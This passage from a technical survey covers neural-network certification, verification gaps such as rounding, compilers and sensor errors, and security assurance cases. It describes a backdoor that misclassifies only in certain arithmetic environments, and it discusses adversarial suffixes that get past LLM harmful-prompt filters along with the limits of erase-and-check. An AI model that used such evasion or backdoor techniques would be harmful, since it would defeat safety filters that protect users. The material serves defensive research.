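The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the error was in the requirement. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

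### Why pictures have no such properties

"Straight ahead" can be written as a range of values for one input, θ, but "contains a bird" can't be written as a range for any pixel, because a bird can appear anywhere, at any size and in any colour. A formula that picked out exactly the pictures with birds would be a perfect bird classifier. Tramèr and colleagues showed a similar result for distances.

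For collision avoidance, the original table can also serve as a complete specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) used it this way for two simplified open-source systems. The researchers ran each network on every entry of its table and stored the entries it got wrong in a second table. The system checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there, so it always agrees with the original table. The second table could be small because the best networks were right on at least 97% of the entries.

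This guarantee holds only at the table's grid points, and most real encounters fall between them. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for aircraft flying at fixed speeds and the same altitude. Neither version shows that the table itself prevents collisions.

### Sensor errors and false signals

The proof concerns the numbers the network receives, which may differ from the real situation. These numbers come from the aircraft's transponder and from sensors such as radar, infrared detectors and cameras, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

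If the measured distance can be wrong by up to 100 feet, the head-on property guarantees a turn only for true distances between 1,600 and 1,700 feet. If the error can exceed 150 feet, the property doesn't guarantee a turn at any distance. Proving it for a larger region would help with ordinary errors, but not against an attacker who sends false signals and can report any position. Such attacks are a practical concern. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which deals with safety software for a fighter jet, cites a 2024 study of wireless attacks on TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry.

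### Decisions over time

The head-on property also shows how little a single correct decision can achieve. In the region it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. Researchers define a near mid-air collision between aircraft at the same altitude as an approach within 500 feet. The network is proved to advise a turn in every situation the property covers, but if the intruder flies straight on at the same altitude, that turn cannot prevent a near-collision, so safety depends on earlier advisories.

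*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee must include how the aircraft move over time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof for the full operating range by working backwards from collisions.

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the previous advisory.
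2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to check which of those positions would have produced the advisory that led to the near-collision.
3. They repeated this step until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a path from a safe start to a near-collision.

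To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. They then replayed each dangerous path on the original networks without rounding.

The assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The search still found near-collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

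Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a system that rounds its inputs to the grid. They found a near-collision at 964 feet per second when the aircraft used the original networks.

Random testing would rarely have revealed these failures. In simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the rate was about one in 21 million. These low rates are reassuring about accidental encounters, but a hostile pilot can choose an encounter that triggers the failure. Bak and Tran also note that no advisory can guarantee safety from a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision.

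These networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that the table-based ACAS Xu is unsafe. But other collision-avoidance networks have similar problems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found that networks that advise climbing or descending are unsafe even in level flight, for at least six of the possible previous advisories.

### How rounding changes a result

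Most proofs treat a network's weights and inputs as real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2^24, but not 16,777,217, which it rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

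(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both results are 1.

Rounding affects verification programs as well as networks. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated error and corrects it if it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a sound result. So, strictly speaking, even the head-on property lacks a complete proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later found inputs for which two other verifiers gave wrong guarantees.

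### Adversarial examples inside certified radii

Jin and colleagues showed that such errors also occur with unmodified test images. For a linear classifier, which multiplies the inputs by weights w and adds a constant b, the exact certified radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than R. The attack moves the input by the computed radius straight towards the boundary between the two labels. It then tries thousands of nearby floating-point values until one changes the label without exceeding the computed radius.

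For neural networks, Jin and colleagues first looked for a slightly altered image with a different label, then asked a verifier to certify the original image at exactly the distance between the two. The verifier should always fail to certify the image, so the success rates in the table should all be zero, apart from the small error probability of randomized smoothing.

| Classifier | Certification method | Attack success |
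|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | exact formula | up to 23% |
| Small network for the digits 0 and 1 | β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Network with 100 hidden units, all ten digits | mixed-integer programming | 15.8% |
| Similar network with only positive hidden weights | mixed-integer programming | 60.8% |
| Smoothed MNIST classifier | randomized smoothing | up to 21% |

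These rates depend on measuring the size of the change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round the size down. With a strict upper limit on the true size, the success rate fell to about 5% for the random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for the linear digit classifiers. Jin and colleagues did not run this stricter test on neural networks.

The practical danger is usually small. In one of the MNIST examples, the computed radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place, and a system that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels, would probably erase such a finely adjusted change to the image. But the error reached about 1,000 for a linear classifier with extremely large inputs and tiny weights, so subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not a reliable fix.

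Jin and colleagues propose replacing each number in the calculation with a range guaranteed to contain the true value, as interval propagation does for a network's inputs. The program rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, then reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not test the repair on neural networks.

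### Networks that behave differently when deployed

A verifier can account for all its own rounding errors and still prove something only about the mathematical network, not about the program that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) exploits this difference with a new kind of backdoor. The backdoor is a unit, added to a digit recogniser, that computes a sum like the one above, so its output depends on the precision or the order of the additions. When that output indicates a particular computing environment, the network gives wrong labels.

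One version classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of the additions. On the same graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together, so a developer who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

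All eight verification methods that Szász and colleagues tried missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order backdoors. That order backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested, but it could activate in others. The attack requires someone to build the network for this purpose and to know something about the computer that will run it, so it matters most to an operator who gets a network from an untrusted supplier.

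The verifier has to follow the precision, rounding and order of operations that the deployed program uses. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the program doesn't use it. Szász and colleagues consider matching the program's arithmetic feasible when the program always performs its operations in the same order, but many systems vary the order to run faster. They don't provide a finished verifier that does this. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent attempt to certify networks under computer arithmetic.

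The verification competition changed its rules in 2026 because of related problems. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated the stated limits very slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Now a counterexample refutes a proof only if it meets the limits without any tolerance when a fixed version of a standard program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details of that program.

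### What a compiler can change

Operators often use a compiler to translate a network into faster code for particular hardware. The compiler may merge or reorder operations, which changes the rounding. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared compiled networks with the originals. In one experiment with 100 MNIST images, a network compiled with Nvidia's TensorRT labeled one unaltered image differently from the original network.

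Such differences were usually rare. Li and colleagues made random changes to images and tested whether the two versions disagreed on more than 0.1% of the altered images. They concluded that the rate was at most 0.1% in 817 of 840 tests and higher in four. The other 19 were inconclusive. These results are averages over random changes, but an attacker can search for the changes that make the two versions disagree.

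Compilers can also have bugs. Li and colleagues reproduced two documented ones, which changed the predicted labels of 52 and 1,942 of 10,000 unaltered test images. Smaller faults can escape an ordinary test. When the researchers changed the weights of one layer by 2%, none of 1,000 test predictions changed, but disagreements on randomly altered images became about 50% more common.

An operator can sometimes extend a certificate to the compiled program by leaving a margin for numerical error. Suppose the proof shows that the "cat" score is at least 1.2 and the "dog" score is 1, and that the program's scores differ from the exact ones by at most 0.05. The program's "cat" score is then at least 1.15 and its "dog" score at most 1.05, so the label stays "cat". It is difficult to prove that the 0.05 limit holds for every permitted input and for the exact program in use. Even the number of images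 processed together can change a decision. With TensorRT, switching from batches of 256 to single images changed 4 of 25,088 decisions by one of the digit recognisers.

For a collision-avoidance network, a simpler option is to run the compiled program on every possible input and record the advisories. The operator can do this if the system rounds its inputs to a grid, as in the method of Bak and Tran, because the network can then receive only a limited number of different inputs. The results account for both arithmetic rounding and compiler faults, provided that the program always gives the same output for the same input. This test is infeasible for pictures, because even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible pictures of the size used in MNIST.

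## What the cases share and a worked security argument

In each of the nine cases, the proven or tested result is narrower than what an operator would want to promise. The table compares the two and lists the main missing premise and the kind of evidence that could support it.

| Case | What was certified | Claim an operator would want | Missing premise | Evidence that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
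| Smoothed ImageNet classifier | correct label within an l2 radius of 0.5 for 49% of 500 test pictures | incoming pictures get correct labels despite attacks | incoming pictures resemble the test pictures | recent labelled samples from the running system |
| Digit recogniser | correct label under all l-infinity changes up to 0.4 for 87.9% of test digits | altered digits get correct labels | no change within the radius alters the true digit | labels from people for digits that someone altered to mislead people |
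| Manipulated pictures with certificates | constant label around the picture received | a certified label is correct | the attacker stayed within the radius, and the original's label was correct | control over how pictures arrive, or an independent check of the label |
| Bird-or-bicycle models and Go programs | nothing for the Go programs; for pictures, a gap between regions with different labels | no confident mistake on any input | the learned rule holds far from the training data | long attack contests with a stated limit on the attackers' computation |
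| Malware detector | correct label under 128 byte edits for 91% of test files | malware authors cannot get programs through | attackers do not pick the unprotected files | miss rates for each kind of malware, measured on new samples |
| Filter for harmful prompts | a block despite up to 20 added tokens, if the filter catches the plain prompt | no forbidden answer in six months | other attempts rarely work, and attackers get few of them | adaptive attacks with the full number of attempts |
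| Partitioned image classifier | correct label despite nine insertions or deletions for half the CIFAR-10 test pictures | nobody can make the model misread a chosen picture | attackers changed no more samples than the certificate covers | records of who supplied each sample |
| Language model's training data | at least 249 changes needed for a harmful tool call, for the median prompt | nobody with less than $10,000 can plant a harmful behaviour | samples are expensive to place, and the base model is clean | account prices, limits per supplier, the base model's history |
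| Collision-avoidance network | a turn in every encounter within a small head-on region | the aircraft avoids collisions | earlier advisories keep the aircraft apart, and the sensors are accurate | a proof over time, and runs of the compiled program on every rounded input |

### Where the cases differ

Certificates match real attacks best in data poisoning, where they count samples and the attacker has to place each one. The malware certificate counts edited bytes, but attackers can easily edit more, and the attacks that worked changed at least 130 times as many bytes as it covers. Erase-and-check can cover the 20 tokens that automated attacks commonly add, but an attacker who learns the limit can add more just as easily. A limit on the count therefore restrains attackers only if each unit takes money or time or risks exposure. The l2 distance between pictures measures none of these, since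 anyone can crop a picture in a second and move it far beyond any certified radius.

The cases also differ in whether the attacker can choose the starting input. A malware author, a person who wants any forbidden answer and a hostile pilot all can, so an average over test inputs is weak evidence about their chances of success. Someone who wants to post one particular picture cannot, so a certificate for that picture is more useful than any average. The attacker's freedom to choose weakens the collision-avoidance proof least, because the proof establishes the required output for every encounter in its region, but a hostile pilot can still choose an encounter outside that region.

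Whether a guarantee is deterministic matters less. An operator who uses smoothing can make faulty certificates very rare while giving up little of the radius. Deterministic verifiers can fail too, and researchers have exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside supposedly exact radii. The main advantage of a deterministic filter is that attackers gain nothing by resubmitting the same input.

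### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured, auditable set of arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety or security. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe three parts in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*.

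- A **claim** is an assertion about the system or one of its components. If nobody justifies it, it is an assumption.
- **Evidence** consists of facts, such as test results or a proof.
- An **argument** is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

A claim such as "the filter is secure" is too vague for any evidence to support directly, so engineers break it into subclaims until each one is specific enough to check. Each step needs a side claim to justify it. For example, replacing a claim about a running program with a claim about a mathematical function requires the side claim that the program computes that function. Most of the premises missing from the nine cases are side claims of this kind.

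A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a prohibited picture that got past the filter. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as finding that all the test pictures came from one old collection. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording defeaters in the case, along with what the engineers did about them, and using these records to judge how much confidence the case deserves.

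### An argument for the upload filter

Take again the invented upload filter that blocks prohibited images. Its operator wants to make this claim, in which all the numbers are invented:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, an attacker with one account and one particular prohibited picture has at most a 5% chance of getting any recognisable version of it past version 4.2 of the filter.

The filter publishes an upload only if it can certify the label "harmless" at an l2 radius of 0.5. It sends everything else to human reviewers, who we assume make no mistakes. Many harmless pictures fail certification, so the reviewers have to check those too.

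The argument that the filter blocks an altered picture is the same as the earlier one for run-time certificates. If the upload is within 0.5 of an original that the classifier labels "prohibited", the upload cannot have a correct certificate for the label "harmless".

The argument depends on five subclaims. A picture counts as protected if a classifier trained on clean data would label it "prohibited" and would still do so after any poisoning of that data within a stated budget.

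| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stays within the radius | a study of past attempts to evade the filter | cropping moves a picture much further |
| The original picture is protected | votes on a random sample of prohibited pictures | the attacker chose the picture for its weakness |
| No certificate is faulty | the smoothing theorem, with fresh noise for each upload | the attacker can predict the noise |
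| Poisoning stays within the budget | records of who supplied the training pictures | an employee added pictures directly |
| The program computes the certified function | comparisons between the compiled program and the original | a software update changed the rounding |

### Adding up the ways to fail

If the attacker succeeds, at least one of the subclaims must be false. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

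P(breach) ≤ P(outside) + P(start) + k·α + P(poison) + P(program).

Here P(outside) is the chance that the attacker goes beyond the radius, and P(start) is the chance that the original picture is unprotected. The attacker makes k attempts, and each certificate has an error probability of at most α. The last two terms are the chance that poisoning exceeds the budget and the chance that the program differs from the certified function in a way that affects an attempt. The bound holds even if these events are dependent.

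With 50 uploads a day for 181 days, k is 9,050. The percentages below are invented, except those for certificate errors, which follow from k and α.

| Way to fail | α = 0.001 | α = 10⁻⁸ | α = 10⁻⁸, with attack tests | The same, but the attacker chooses the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes outside the radius | 30% | 30% | 3% | 3% or more |
| Original picture unprotected | 2% | 2% | 2% | up to 100% |
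| Certificate errors | 905% | 0.009% | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| Poisoning beyond the budget | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Program differs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Upper limit on the chance of a breach** | none below 100% | 33.5% | 6.5% | none below 100% |

At the usual error probability of α = 0.001, certificate errors alone make the bound useless. Lowering α fixes this with little downside. Certificate errors would then add only about 0.9 percentage points to the bound, even for an attacker with 100 accounts and 905,000 attempts.

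The largest term is now the 30% of attackers who go outside the radius. The second column counts all of them as successes. Suppose the operator hires testers to crop, rotate and redraw pictures, and they succeed in 10% of trials with the full 9,050 uploads. The operator can then replace the 30% with 30% × 10% = 3%. But this part of the argument rests on tests, and holds only if real attackers do no better than the testers.

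The total of 6.5% still exceeds the 5% target. If the operator improves the filter so that the testers succeed in 4% of trials, the total falls to 4.7%. Making the certificates ten times as reliable would lower the total by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The last column covers an attacker who would accept any prohibited picture. The 2% came from a random sample, so it no longer applies when the attacker chooses the picture. An attacker with ten randomly chosen pictures has an 18% chance that at least one is unprotected, and an attacker with 100 has an 87% chance. If the attacker can recognise weak pictures in advance, one may be enough. The density-ratio bound rises from 2% to 100% once attackers can make some pictures 50 times as common as in the sample. The operator would need to find and repair the weak pictures, or limit the claim to attackers who cannot choose their pictures, because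 more certificates of the same kind would not solve this.

### How far to trust the total

An operator can measure the share of unprotected pictures by testing, and the figure for certificate errors comes from a theorem. The figures for poisoning and program faults are mostly judgements. For example, nobody has the long record of comparable filters needed to calculate that poisoning exceeds the budget 1% of the time.

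Specialists in assurance cases are cautious about such totals for this reason. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single number can express the confidence a case deserves, and that assessors should also consider the objections and the doubts that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports their view that the absolute probabilities for high-level claims mean little, and that engineers should use them only for comparisons, such as deciding where more work would help most. The operator can use the 6.5% in this way to see that edits outside the radius deserve more attention than certificate errors, but it is poor evidence that 65 of 1,000 attackers would succeed.

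Assuming that the five failures are independent would lower the limit only from 6.5% to 6.4%. The assumption can cause a larger error when an operator adds a second defence. Suppose a second filter misses 10% of prohibited pictures. The limit falls to 0.65% if the two filters fail independently, but stays at 6.5% if the same pictures get past both. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming independent failures and recommend measuring how far they coincide. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives different calculations for different degrees of dependence between subclaims.

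*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that engineers should not pool evidence that is valid under different conditions. For the filter, the sample of prohibited pictures might date from 2026, the attack tests might cover version 4.1, and the program comparison might cover one type of processor. The total applies only where all three are valid, so the case should also list the changes that require new evidence, such as retraining or a new compiler.

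### Partial protection and security theatre

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", making people feel safer without protecting them much. They worry that operators who hear "guarantee" will see no need for other defences and stop improving their models. They point to a similar risk with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published results reveal about individuals, because companies can use it as advertising.

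Cullen and colleagues also present the opposing view, that any improvement from a certificate makes a model more secure even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this but still consider theatre likely, because researchers present certificates as proof of resilience. Another possible defence is that certificates are currently tools for technical users, and that clear explanations for everyone else can come later. They reply that technical users need to understand the limits too, and that others may overestimate the protection if nobody explains it.

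The worked example gives the opposing view some support. 70% of the attackers in it stay within the radius, and with the certificate they add only 0.009 percentage points to the limit, through faulty certificates. Without a certificate, the operator would have to rely on tests for these attackers as well. If 10% of them succeeded, the limit would rise from 6.5% to 13.5%.

But partial protection can make a system worse in other ways. Smoothing let more unedited malware past the malware detector, and the digit recogniser's certificates guaranteed mistakes on some altered digits. Erase-and-check with a deterministic filter only adds protection, because it blocks everything the plain filter blocks, but it raises more false alarms and needs more computation. An operator therefore has to compare the whole system with and without the certificate.

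The warning about presentation is also justified. An operator who mistook the certificate for the whole security claim would report a 0.009% chance of a breach instead of 6.5%, more than 700 times too low. Some researchers have also overstated what run-time certificates prove. Cullen and colleagues' claim that operators respond by neglecting other defences is less certain. It is still a prediction, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

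### The critique from road-vehicle assurance

A note on formal verification by Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, in the 2020 collection by Bloomfield and colleagues, is more dismissive. They call the property that a certificate establishes around one input "pointwise robustness", and they "fail to see the claim" that it could support about the safety of an autonomous vehicle.

Their reasons are that nobody can list all future inputs in advance, that the regions around the inputs are arbitrary because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, and that attackers have simpler options than invisible changes, such as covering a stop sign. They treat the collision-avoidance network as an exception because engineers had already specified the system's behaviour in a table. They expect that some vehicle planning components could be verified similarly, but think this may be impossible for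 vision systems.

Most of the nine cases support these objections. The digit recogniser shows how poorly pixel distance can match human judgement, and the malware writers had easier options than small edits. But the conclusion is too strong for security in general. In the upload filter's argument, pointwise robustness supports the claim that an attacker who stays within 0.5 of a protected picture cannot get it published unless a certificate or the program is faulty, or poisoning exceeds the budget. The operator doesn't need to predict future uploads, because the filter certifies each one as it arrives. A system that looks for copies of a known picture can also certify that picture in advance.

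The critique is more convincing for road vehicles. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, and a certificate for small pixel changes does not limit that attacker.

### How published templates use robustness evidence

Several groups have published templates for assurance cases about machine learning. Of these, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses certificates in the most detail. It presents a method called AMLAS, whose template for verifying a model has one branch for tests and another for formal proofs. In the proof branch, developers must prove that the model has some property and also justify that the property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its surroundings. Those two justifications correspond closely to the premises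 missing from the arguments about the digit recogniser and the collision-avoidance network.

Their example is a detector that must find stop signs in rain, fog and glare. A tool called DeepCert represents fog as an image change of adjustable strength. For each picture in a verification set, it proves that no fog below a certain strength causes a wrong label. In an illustrative graph, the detector meets its accuracy requirement up to a fog strength of 0.5. If the vehicle will encounter only thinner fog than that, the developers can use this result to support the robustness claim.

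The proof matches the claim better here than in most of the nine cases, because fog strength has a physical meaning and no attacker controls the fog. The proof still covers only the pictures in the verification set. Paterson and colleagues also caution that measures of local robustness can lose their meaning for safety, and that the proof methods cannot yet handle many of the networks used in industry. If the vehicle's computer needs a network with less precise weights, they require the developers to repeat the verification on that hardware.

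In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues give certificates a smaller role. They state that checks of pointwise robustness add only limited confidence, and that small disturbances pose very little risk in practice to systems such as autonomous vehicles. They suggest answering the defeater that an algorithm is unstable with tests on slightly disturbed inputs, or with a group of models, rather than with a proof. But they also cite a method in which formal verification of robustness contributes to initial confidence, which a record of successful operation then raises. This method works better for accidents than for attacks, because a year without a breach may only mean that no capable attacker has tried. They also list poisoned training data as a defeater, which a poisoning certificate could help to answer.

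*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines robustness verification with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Such a profile would supply the missing premise about incoming pictures for the ImageNet classifier, but it would not help the malware detector, because attackers can change the profile by choosing different files.

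In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) build assurance cases for language models without using certificates as evidence. Their case for code-writing systems relies on software tests and a check for common vulnerabilities. Their case for ordinary text relies on filters, including one that looks for improbable wording and one that rephrases suspicious prompts. They mark known weaknesses as defeaters in the diagrams and expect some attacks to succeed, so they judge a case largely by how well the operator investigates incidents and updates the defences.

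This suits the prompt filters, where attackers can always reword a request. But the text case has separate goals for handwritten and automated attacks, and a certificate could support part of the goal for automated ones. If the plain filter catches a request, erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch it with any automatically generated ending of up to 20 tokens. The operator would still need to test longer endings and handwritten prompts.
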